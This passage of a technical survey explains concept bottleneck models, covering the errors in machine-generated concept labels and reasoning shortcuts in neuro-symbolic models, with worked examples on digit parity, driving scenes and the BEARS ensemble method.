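Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts separately from the label predictor on Elements, a dataset of simple objects such as a red striped square. The task has 36 classes, each a combination of shape, colour and texture. They compared the usual label predictor, which learns from the model's own concepts and can therefore adapt to faulty ones, with a fixed rule that gives the correct class when the concepts are correct.

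| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

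All six models would look nearly perfect if judged only by the learned predictor. Concept accuracy can also be misleading when most concepts are absent, as in the Grounding DINO row, where the detector often missed the concepts that were present.

As with human labels, random errors largely cancel out over many images, but systematic ones do not. If an annotator reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the concept predictor can lower its loss by learning to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the image network's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is best by this measure, yet the model trained on its labels did by far the worst with the fixed rule. The correlation can help explain a failure, but it does not seem reliable for choosing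 an annotator, and computing it requires true concept labels.

The second row of the table concerns post-hoc CBMs that learn their concepts from another collection of images. Even perfect labels don't help if "striped" looks different in that collection. A developer can check for this without concept labels by training a classifier that uses the network's features to tell the two collections apart. The risk is greater when the classifier performs better. On Elements, the classifier's performance had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy.

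### Estimating the noise in CLIP's scores

One probabilistic response is to attach an error range to each score. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for explaining an already trained network. Like a label-free CBM, the method starts from CLIP's similarity scores, but it also measures how well the network's own features can reproduce them.

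Let θ be the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the concept. A second angle, α, measures the mismatch between CLIP's scores for that concept over a set of images and the best reproduction of them from the network's features. The method assumes that the true score lies between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which gives

estimate = cos θ · cos α

error = sin θ · sin α

Suppose CLIP's score is 0.25. The result is 0.25 ± 0.14 if the features reproduce the concept's scores well (cos α = 0.99), and 0.13 ± 0.84 if they reproduce them poorly (cos α = 0.5). The method then fits a linear model from the concept scores to the network's outputs, and keeps the weights of noisy concepts closer to zero. Doubling a concept's average error cuts the prior variance of its weight to a quarter.

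Piratla and colleagues ranked concepts by their importance to a scene classifier and compared the ranks with those from human concept labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method's ranks for the most important concepts differed by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.19 for a method based on label-free CBMs and 0.16 for one based on post-hoc CBMs. Their method's explanations also changed less when they switched to another collection of images.

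However, the error range does not include CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP gives every crow a high score for "black tail", even one with a white tail, and the network's features reproduce those scores, α will be small. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model gaps in CLIP's knowledge of a concept. The range also gives little information about an individual photograph, because α is the same for every image and only CLIP's score varies.

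### What a distribution-free guarantee covers

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) selects generated concepts with a statistical guarantee. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches each image for the candidates listed for the image's class. Grounding DINO gives each box it draws a confidence between 0 and 1. The method accepts a concept if this confidence is at least 1 − λ, so it accepts more concepts when λ is larger.

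Three losses, all computed from the embeddings of images and phrases, measure the quality of the accepted set:

- Discriminability compares the accepted concepts' total similarity to the image with that of all the concepts listed for other classes.
- Coverage measures how far, on average, each candidate for the class is in meaning from the nearest accepted concept.
- Diversity measures how much of the variety in the full candidate list is missing from the accepted set.

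The user sets a limit α for each loss. Using N calibration images, the method finds the smallest λ for which

average loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/N

With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 images, the average must be at most 0.1992. The small correction allows for the limited number of images. The method finds a value of λ this way for each of the three losses and uses the largest.

Under the theorem, the expected value of each loss on a new image is then at most its limit. The theorem is distribution-free because it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. It does assume that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one collection satisfy this, but photographs from a new camera or region may not. The limits must also be achievable, because if no λ meets a limit, the method accepts every box and the loss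 may still be too high.

The guarantee concerns averages, so individual images can exceed the limits. It applies to the concept sets that the method assigns to images of known class, not to the trained CBM's later predictions. Above all, it does not limit how many accepted concepts are false, because accepting another concept never raises any of the three losses, even if the concept is not in the image. In Li and Huai's example, a mistaken "yellow eyes" is excluded because the detector's confidence in it is low. They credit the discriminability criterion, but adding "yellow eyes" would have lowered the discriminability loss.

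In the experiments, the losses stayed within their limits. On CIFAR-10, for example, the discriminability loss was 0.68 with a limit of 0.7, compared with 0.99 for VLG-CBM. Task accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, about one point above VLG-CBM. Neither result is evidence that the concepts are more often true. The same statistical approach could limit the average number of false concepts per image, but people would first have to check the concepts in the calibration images.

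### The case for machine-written labels

Many tasks would have no concept labels without machine labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled up to 1,000 images per concept at a cost of $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for all 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

The same work compared GPT-4.1's labels with CUB's human annotations on 293 attributes. They agreed on 65.9% of the labels when the model received only the concept's name and a grid of 25 images. Adding 25 example images of the concept raised this to 69.5%, and presenting the images one at a time raised it to 74.0%. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250. Some disagreements are probably errors by CUB's workers, so the figures do not directly measure how often GPT-4.1 was wrong.

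The small LLaVA model and GPT-4.1 are both much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate how well models can now label concepts. But a better annotator cannot fix a bottleneck that works equally well with random words, and if the annotator is told the class, its concept labels can still simply encode the class.

Debole and colleagues suggest collecting human labels for the concepts that the machine labels badly and accounting for the annotator's confidence during training, though they did not test either idea. People can also estimate a concept's error rate by checking a small random sample of its labels. If they check 100 and find ten wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. A random sample may miss rare cases, such as a crow with a white tail, so the check should also include images in which the concept appears without its usual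 context or is missing from it.

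## Predicting the parity of two digits: correct answers from wrong concepts

A developer without reliable concept labels can train a CBM on task labels alone. If the rules that link concepts to labels are known, the developer can also build them into the model, hoping that only the right concepts will lead to the right answers. A task with two handwritten digits shows how this can fail.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model sees images of two digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. The concepts are the two digits. In the training data, a 3 and an 8 are labelled "odd", with no label for either digit.

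Concept predictors for birds can use the head to predict the tail's colour because certain heads and tails appear together in the photographs. In the digit task, a model can learn the wrong concepts even when every pair of digits is equally common, because the parity rule gives the same answer for many different pairs.

### How DeepProbLog combines rules with probabilities

Researchers call models that combine neural networks with logical rules neuro-symbolic. A standard example is DeepProbLog, from 2018. Its network outputs a probability for each possible digit in each image, and a logic program states which pairs of digits have an odd sum. To get the probability of a label, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that the rules map to it:

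P(y | x₁, x₂) = Σ P(c₁ | x₁) · P(c₂ | x₂), over all pairs (c₁, c₂) for which the rules give y

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the network outputs these probabilities:

| Image | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Four pairs have an odd sum. Their probabilities are 0.56 for (0, 1), 0.02 for (1, 0), 0.02 for (1, 2) and 0.08 for (2, 1), for a total of 0.68. If the training label is "odd", the loss is −ln 0.68 = 0.39. The calculation uses only sums and products, so gradients pass through the rules to the network, which learns to raise the total.

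Exchanging the left image's probabilities for 0 and 2 gives the pair (0, 1) a probability of 0.08 and (2, 1) a probability of 0.56, so the total is still 0.68. The loss is the same whether the network classifies the left digit as a 0 or a 2.

### Counting the shortcuts by hand

Suppose that one network reads both images and treats all images of the same digit alike. A map α from true digits to output digits then describes everything it has learned about the concepts. With three digits there are 3³ = 27 such maps, and six of them give the correct parity for every pair:

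| Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Swaps 0 and 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Merges 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Merges 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Merges 0 and 2, reverses parity |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Merges 0 and 2, reverses parity |

The first four maps keep each digit's parity. The last two reverse it for every digit, which also works because reversing the parity of both digits leaves the parity of their sum unchanged. Only the first map is correct, so the other five are reasoning shortcuts.

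With all ten digits, a map that keeps parity has five choices for each digit, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such maps. The same number of maps reverse parity, and only one of the 19,531,250 in total is correct.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace reasoning shortcuts to the rules, the combinations in the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. The network's design matters a lot in the three-digit example. If each image has its own network, 20 combinations of maps preserve every label instead of six. If one network reads both images together, it can output any pair with the right parity. Five pairs have an even sum and four have an odd sum, so 5⁵ × 4⁴ = 800,000 maps preserve every label. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore have their models process each digit separately.

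The rules matter just as much. If the task is to predict the sum itself, only the correct map works. Two images of the digit d sum to 2d, which means α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d.

That argument requires pairs of equal digits in the training data. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse an addition task whose only training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, and so does one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data would rule out both models.

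With only the digits 0 and 1, the parity task has two solutions: the correct map, and the swap, which reads each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this task 20 times. It learned the swap in 11 runs, close to the 10 expected if both solutions were equally likely.

### Defining the intended semantics

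For models with fixed rules, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions. Let K be the rules, θ the network's parameters and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the n training examples. The model takes a shortcut if

(1/n) Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ; K) is at its maximum, but P_θ(C | X) ≠ P*(C | X)

where P* is the true distribution of the concepts. In other words, the model fits the labels as well as possible, but its concepts are wrong.

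A CBM usually learns its label predictor as well. Without concept labels or fixed rules, nothing ties the output "7" to the numeral 7. A model that outputs 7 for every 3 and 3 for every 7 is still usable if its label predictor takes the exchange into account and a user can find out about it. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore judge the concepts and the label predictor together. If c stands for the true concepts and ĉ for the model's, the model has the intended semantics when

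α(c) = ψ(π(c)) and β(ĉ) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(ĉ)))

Here π reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each one, never giving two values of a concept the same name. The function β is the label predictor and β* is the correct rule. The first equation requires each learned concept to match exactly one true concept. The second requires the label predictor to undo the reordering and renaming and then apply the correct rule, even to combinations of concept values that never occurred in training.

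A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but has learned the wrong concepts, the wrong rules or both.

Learning the rules allows many more shortcuts. With the digits 0, 1 and 2, let the label predictor be a table with nine entries, one for each pair of outputs. The network cannot give an even digit and an odd digit the same output, because a single table entry would then need to be both "odd" and "even". This leaves two groups of maps:

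- Six maps give every digit a different output. Exactly one table fits each of them, and all six combinations have the intended semantics.
- Six maps merge 0 and 2. They use only four entries of the table, so the other five can hold anything. Each map therefore has 2⁵ = 32 possible tables, which makes 192 joint shortcuts.

Many of the 192 differ only in entries that the model never uses, but a user's correction can make the model use them. Suppose a model outputs 0 for images of both 0 and 2. If a user correctly changes the output for an image of a 2 from 0 to 2, the model then takes its answer from an entry that training never set.

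The map that swaps 0 and 2 was a shortcut under fixed rules, but with learned rules it has the intended semantics. Fixed rules name each output in advance, whereas with learned rules someone has to work out the names afterwards by comparing the outputs with labelled images.

### When training must find the right concepts

Counting maps seems to cover only models that always give the same output for the same digit. A real network can be unsure or can treat two images of a 3 differently. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the count is still enough under three assumptions:

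- The input determines the concepts, so a good enough network could always recover them.
- The concepts determine the label without any randomness.
- The label predictor gains nothing when the concept predictor spreads its probability over several combinations.

To state the third assumption exactly, let c and c′ be two combinations for which the label predictor ω prefers different labels. For every λ between 0 and 1, the assumption requires

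max_y ω(λ·c + (1 − λ)·c′)_y < max( max_y ω(c)_y , max_y ω(c′)_y )

The left side is the highest label probability when the model gives c a probability of λ and c′ the rest. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If c means "odd" and c′ means "even", a split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the label "odd" a probability of only 0.6, while giving c all the probability would raise it to 1. A label predictor that first rounded 0.6 up to 1 would violate the condition.

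By the theorem, if no joint shortcut exists among the definite maps and tables, every model that meets the third assumption and fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics.

If only one map produces all the right labels for a given table, a network that departs from it can't fit the labels perfectly. Such a network must partly follow another map, which gives a wrong label for at least one combination of digits. If it follows the other map for some images of that combination, it gets their labels wrong. If it instead divides its probability between the maps on each image, the third assumption keeps the label's probability below 1.

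The third assumption also excludes the kind of leakage in which a model outputs 0.95 for "black wings" to signal a crow and 0.99 to signal a raven. This works only if the label predictor can assign high probability to "crow" at 0.95 and to a different species at 1. A linear label predictor can do this with some weights, so the theorem doesn't cover every CBM.

Plain addition satisfies the theorem's condition even when the model learns its rules. If two different digits a and b had the same output, the pairs (a, a) and (b, b) would give the label predictor the same input, although their sums differ. So each digit must have its own output, and the training pairs then determine the whole table.

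### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on addition and parity without concept labels. The table shows F1 scores for labels, concepts and rules. To score the concepts, they first matched the model's outputs to the true digits in the most favourable way. To score the rules, they renamed the true digits to fit this matching and entered them into the label predictor.

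| Model | Addition: labels / concepts / rules | Parity: labels / concepts / rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rules | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – |
| CBM without concept labels | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 |

Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rules as a table, like the one in the example with three digits. The self-explaining network also learns to reconstruct the image from its concepts.

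On addition, the first three models learned almost perfect concepts from sums alone. On parity, the models predicted most labels correctly, but none had a concept score above 0.5. An ensemble designed to flag shortcuts reached 0.30.

Deep Symbolic Learning's score of 0.07 suggests that it learned "even" and "odd" instead of the ten digits. A model that used one output for all even digits and another for all odd ones would get the same score. The best matching would assign each output to one digit, such as 4 and 7. The model would label every 4 correctly, but only a fifth of the images it labeled 4 would really be 4s, so the F1 score for that digit would be 0.33. The same is true for 7, and the other eight digits would score zero, which gives an average of 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such merging to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest solution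 that fits.

This also explains why the rule scores on parity are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A model that uses only two of its ten outputs uses only four of the 100 entries in its table, so when the researchers entered the true digits, most of the answers came from entries that training had never set.

Even on addition, the CBM's good result depended on a small loss term based on the entropy of its concept outputs. Without this term, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the rule score from 1.00 to 0.37. The absence of shortcuts among definite maps therefore did not ensure correct concepts and rules in practice. The theorem applies only to models that fit the labels perfectly and meet its third assumption, and this CBM may have done neither.

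The same pattern appeared on a version of Clevr, a collection of computer-generated scenes, here with two to four simple objects each. A logical formula over properties such as colour and shape assigned each scene to one of three classes. DeepProbLog, which was given the formula, scored 0.99 on labels and 0.25 on concepts. The CBM scored 0.99 and 0.19, and its rule score was 0.01.

### Digits in an unseen order

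Wrong rules can remain hidden until a model is tested on a new combination of digits. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues left out all training pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by coding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second code from the first. Two digits of the same parity give 0, for an even sum, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, for an odd sum. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

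The researchers trained a CBM with and without two kinds of supervision. Concept labels identified the digits in the images, and rule labels trained the label predictor directly on pairs of true digits and their parity.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label F1, familiar order | Label F1, unseen order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
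| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Every pair in the unseen order has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means the model answered "even" almost every time. It had learned a rule that scored worse on these pairs than guessing would.

Concept labels alone did not solve the problem because they do not determine the rules. Even if a model recognises every digit, its training data omits 25 of the 100 possible pairs, so its table could hold either answer for each of those. With both kinds of supervision, the model answered correctly on pairs in the unseen order. However, its rule score on those pairs was only 0.69 and varied widely between runs, so the researchers do not conclude that it learned the intended semantics.

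The second row is more surprising. Parity does not depend on the order of the digits, and the same network reads both images. A model that applied the parity rule to its own outputs would therefore get a reversed pair right whenever it got the original right, even with the wrong concepts. The rule labels evidently did not make the CBM apply the rule in this way.

Because of the same symmetry, a model with the correct rules built in could take any of the five shortcuts counted earlier and still pass the test. Exposing those shortcuts would require a question whose answer depends on more than the digits' parity, such as what the two digits add up to.

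### Remedies that did not work

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried methods that other researchers use to improve concepts without labelling them:

- Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts and some extra variables for style, which should be hard if 1 and 3 have the same output.
- Entropy maximisation encourages the model to use all ten outputs about equally often.
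- Contrastive learning pulls together the outputs for altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those for different images.

The researchers combined these three methods with concept labels for a growing number of digits. The concept labels improved every measure, but adding the methods, even all three together, did not improve the concepts or rules beyond what the labels alone achieved. Training on rule labels did not help either. Contrastive learning did reduce merging. The results on Clevr were similar.

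The self-explaining network merged almost no digits by the researchers' measure, yet its concept score on parity was only 0.49, so less merging may not be enough to make a model learn the right concepts. A model could, for example, use five outputs for odd digits and five for even digits, and choose within each group by the slant of the handwriting. It would use all ten outputs and get every parity label right, but no output would stand for a particular digit.

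With fixed rules, the problem would remain even if each digit had its own output. There are 120 ways to rename the five even digits among themselves, and 120 ways to rename the five odd ones. Including maps that reverse parity, 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800 one-to-one maps preserve every label.

### Adding a task, a constraint or a label

A second task that uses the same concepts can remove shortcuts that give wrong answers on it. In the example with three digits, suppose the model also has to use a fixed rule to say which of two digits is larger. The fact that 2 is larger than 0 is enough to eliminate all five shortcuts, because none of them gives 2 a larger output than 0. The fact that 0 + 2 = 2 eliminates only two of the five.

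For fixed rules, a computer can check before any training whether more than one map from digits to values satisfies them. Takemura and colleagues treat the rules as constraints and search for a second map that satisfies them all. One of their examples has four outputs, for the digits 0 to 3, and each output must have a different value. The rules require the outputs for 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and those for 1 and 2 to do the same. Eight maps satisfy these rules. Fixing the output for 1 at its correct value leaves two, which differ by swapping the values for 0 and 3. Fixing the output for 0 as well leaves only the correct map.

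This example needs two labels because the rules do not connect the two pairs of digits. Connecting all the digits does not always rule out shortcuts. Suppose the outputs for 0, 1 and 2 must each be one more than the previous output, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but moving all three one step around the circle does not. Checking only for swaps would miss these shortcuts, although one label is enough to remove them.

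Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules leaves only the correct map is coNP-complete in general. An alternative map is easy to verify once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out alternatives in every case. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints is also hard. In practice, their searches on eight benchmark tasks took less than a second each, with a limit of 10,000 maps. All eight tasks had shortcuts when several outputs could share a value, and six still had them when each value could occur only once.

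The researchers then removed shortcuts by fixing one output at a time. The four tasks with digits needed only one or two fixed outputs. A task with patterns of coloured shapes needed all eight of its outputs fixed, and a driving task needed all 21, which amounts to labelling every concept. The method reportedly failed on two other tasks, which is hard to explain because fixing every output must leave a single map. For the tasks without digits, the counts come from only two to eight artificial examples each, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

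Repairing the ten-digit parity task in this way also requires at least one label for every digit, because a digit without a label can still take any of five values, however many other digits have labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes one labelled image per digit. This takes little labelling, but it works only if the network generalizes from each image to the same digit in other people's handwriting.

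### How far the toy task carries

One objection is that a model that learns only "even" and "odd" has learned the concepts that matter, because the task requires only the parity of each digit. If the vocabulary contained only those two concepts, the same model would have the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that the number of shortcuts depends on the choice of concepts and that a coarser vocabulary can reduce it.

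That is a good reason to choose concepts no finer than the task requires, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the concepts. A digit reader trained on parity would be useless for addition, and a user who saw "4" next to an image of an 8 would be misled even if the answer was right. With fixed rules, even coarser concepts can get the wrong names, as in the 11 runs where 0 and 1 were swapped.

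A count of the shortcuts a model could learn also doesn't show whether it will learn one. The experiments partly address this, since the tested models did take shortcuts on parity and Clevr. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) reports a similar result on a card task. Each card's value is its rank multiplied by a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6. Five training runs converged to the same accuracy on the task but to very different accuracies on the individual cards. These shortcuts did not occur when every card had a unique value.

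Photographs are harder to analyse than digits. A bird's belly may be hidden, so the image does not always determine the concepts, and two birds with the same listed concepts may belong to different species. Both cases violate the theorem's assumptions. A count of zero would then guarantee nothing, and shortcuts can still exist.

Unlike most CBMs for birds, the models in the main parity experiments had no concept labels, so the parity results apply most directly to concepts without labels. In the illustrative classifier for crows, ravens and gulls, "black wings" and "black bill" have the same weights for every species. If neither concept has labels, the model can swap them without changing any score. If only "black wings" has labels, the output for "black bill" can copy the output for "black wings", as in the earlier example of wings and tail, because the two concepts agree in all three species.

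## Pedestrians and red lights: can uncertainty expose a reasoning shortcut?

Drivers stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a model that learns only which actions are safe can confuse the two and still stop every time. Researchers often study this shortcut with BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with traffic rules. BDD-OIA is part of rsbench, a set of tasks that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*.

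Concept labels could prevent the confusion, but they are expensive. A less expensive option is a model that reports uncertainty about whether it has detected a pedestrian or a red light, so that users know not to rely on either concept.

### A shortcut that fails in an emergency

BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images and 4,572 test images. The model predicts which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It first predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts, and fixed rules connect these to the actions. A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle such as a pedestrian means "stop", and "stop" rules out "forward". The images come with concept labels, but researchers usually leave these out of training and use them only to score the model's concepts.

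Suppose a model outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues' survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, considers a second rule for emergencies, which lets the vehicle go even at a red light, as long as there is no pedestrian.

| Scene | Model's concept | Model's action, usual rule | Model's action, emergency | Correct action, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
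| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Clear road | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

Under the usual rule, the confusion makes no difference, but in an emergency the vehicle drives towards the pedestrian. A model with the opposite confusion, which outputs "pedestrian" for both, would be safer because its only mistake would be to wait at red lights it could cross. The training labels fit both of these models and the correct one equally well.

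Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA, because the original is not suited to testing such a change of rules. Their generator picks the safe actions, then concepts that imply them, and then renders a three-dimensional traffic scene. They trained five kinds of model under the usual rules and tested them under rules that let an ambulance cross red lights. The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

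| Model | Actions, usual rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Like DeepProbLog, a Logic Tensor Network has built-in rules, but it evaluates them with degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The last two models have no concept layer, so the researchers extracted concepts from their internal activations afterwards.

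Every model did worse under the emergency rules. DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network also used few of the possible combinations of concepts, as models would if they treated pedestrians and red lights as the same concept. But the size of the drop in performance is a poor measure of concept quality, since CLIP had the lowest concept score and the smallest drop. The ordinary network has no written rules to replace, so its large drop may have little to do with its concepts.

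The CBM had about 700 training examples with labels for nine important concepts, including red lights and people. Its concept score of 0.61 was the best of the five but still low for a safety decision. The researchers attribute its poor action score to its linear label predictor, which was too simple for the driving rules.

### What an aware model would output

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) propose a way to make shortcuts visible instead of removing them. They want a model to be confident only about concepts that the task labels determine, without losing task accuracy or needing many concept labels.

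Let G be the true concepts and C the model's concepts. Among all the models that fit the task labels as well as possible, the ideal one has the highest entropy

H(C | G)

The ideal model is certain of a combination of concepts if no other combination can explain the label. If n combinations explain it equally well, the model gives each a probability of 1/n, which produces the maximum entropy, log n. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, and the label fits both "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light". The model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. It still recognises a green light with confidence, because confusing that with a red light would lead to the wrong action.

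Such a model can't tell pedestrians from red lights any better than before, but its output now shows that confusion. A designer could then make the vehicle stop in an emergency whenever the probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.5.

### Why separate probabilities force a choice

DeepProbLog normally predicts each concept separately from the image, as a plain CBM does. Let p be the probability of a pedestrian and q that of a red light. The vehicle stops unless both are absent, so

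P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, for example, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

To express "one or the other", the model would have to give each single concept a probability of 0.5, and give "both" and "neither" zero. Setting p and q to 0.5 does not achieve this:

| Combination | One or the other | p = q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.25 |
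| Only a red light | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The probability of stopping is now only 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.29 on an image labelled "stop". "Both" has zero probability only if p or q is 0, and "neither" has zero probability only if p or q is 1. The only solutions are therefore p = 1 with q = 0 and the reverse, and each commits the model to a single concept.

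Since "both" also means "stop", the model fits the label perfectly whenever p or q is 1. The other probability can take any value, so a perfect fit leaves room for uncertainty about only one of the two concepts. Training therefore pushes at least one of the probabilities towards 1. Which one can depend on the network's starting weights or on which pattern is easier to learn. Similarly, the digit model swapped 0 and 1 in about half of its training runs.

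### How BEARS trains models to disagree

An average of several models can split all its probability between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light", which a single model of this kind cannot do. If one member of an ensemble gives the first a probability of 1 and another gives the second a probability of 1, their average gives each 0.5 and "neither" zero, so the ensemble still predicts "stop" with certainty. The ensemble must average the probabilities of whole combinations, because averaging p and q separately and then multiplying them would bring back the 25% for "neither".

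BEARS trains its members one after another. Member t maximises

log P_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(P_t(C | x) ‖ average of members 1 to t) + γ₂ · H(P_t(C | x))

The log-likelihood rewards correct task labels. The KL divergence rewards concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average, and the entropy rewards uncertainty in a member's own predictions. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the three terms.

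Suppose the first member outputs "only a red light" for every pedestrian. The second member's KL divergence is 0 if it does the same and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it outputs "only a pedestrian", which fits the label "stop" equally well. Disagreeing about a green light would also raise the divergence, but the member would then predict the wrong action, which would lower its likelihood. The members should therefore disagree mainly about concepts that the labels don't determine.

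Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble of this kind can reach the ideal, but it might need as many members as there are solutions that fit the labels. That number is extremely large for the driving task. Their experiments used five members for digits and 20 for driving, since a few conflicting members can already reveal much of the ambiguity.

### Calibration on digits and driving

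The researchers compared BEARS with other ways of adding uncertainty to DeepProbLog. The digit task in the table is the one from the previous section, with four training sums and two shortcuts. Calibration errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Digits: label accuracy | Digits: concept calibration error | Driving: action F1 | Driving: concept F1 | Driving: concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
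| DeepProbLog alone | 98% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| ProbCBM's concept layer | 98% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Standard deep ensemble | 99% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 99% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

BEARS had the lowest concept calibration error on both digits and driving, by a wide margin on digits. Its label accuracy on digits was as good as any other method's, and its action score on driving was 0.02 below that of DeepProbLog on its own. Concept accuracy on digits was 43% for every method, so BEARS made the model less confident in its wrong concepts without correcting them. On sums missing from training, it cut the calibration error from 0.87 to 0.38, though only 6% of the predicted sums were right.

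The digit results also suggest that uncertainty rises for the ambiguous concepts. The training sums determine how a model must classify images of 0 and 1, but one shortcut also outputs 1 for images of 3, so only the output 0 is unambiguous. BEARS gave low uncertainty to 0 and high uncertainty to the other four digits. On another digit task, where 49 solutions fit the training sums, BEARS cut the concept calibration error from 0.81 to 0.25 and raised label accuracy from 71% to 93%.

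The driving results are weaker evidence than the digit results that BEARS finds the ambiguous concepts. The researchers set γ₂ to zero for the digit tasks, which rewarded only disagreement between members. For driving, they set γ₂ to 1 and γ₁ to 0.1, which also rewarded each member directly for being unsure. If many concepts are wrong, lowering confidence in all of them will improve calibration, whether or not the method identifies the ambiguous ones.

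The improvement looked much larger when concepts were grouped by the actions they affect. The error for forward and stop concepts fell from 0.75 to 0.14, while the average over individual concepts was still 0.58. Grouping may lower the error by letting overconfidence in one concept offset underconfidence in another. The absolute values on digits should also be treated with some caution. A model that is always certain and right 43% of the time should have a calibration error of 0.57, not 0.69, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute values.

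BEARS also takes longer to train. The total time grows with the number of members, and on digits the fifth member took about four times as long per batch as the fifth member of a standard ensemble.

### Choosing which concepts to label

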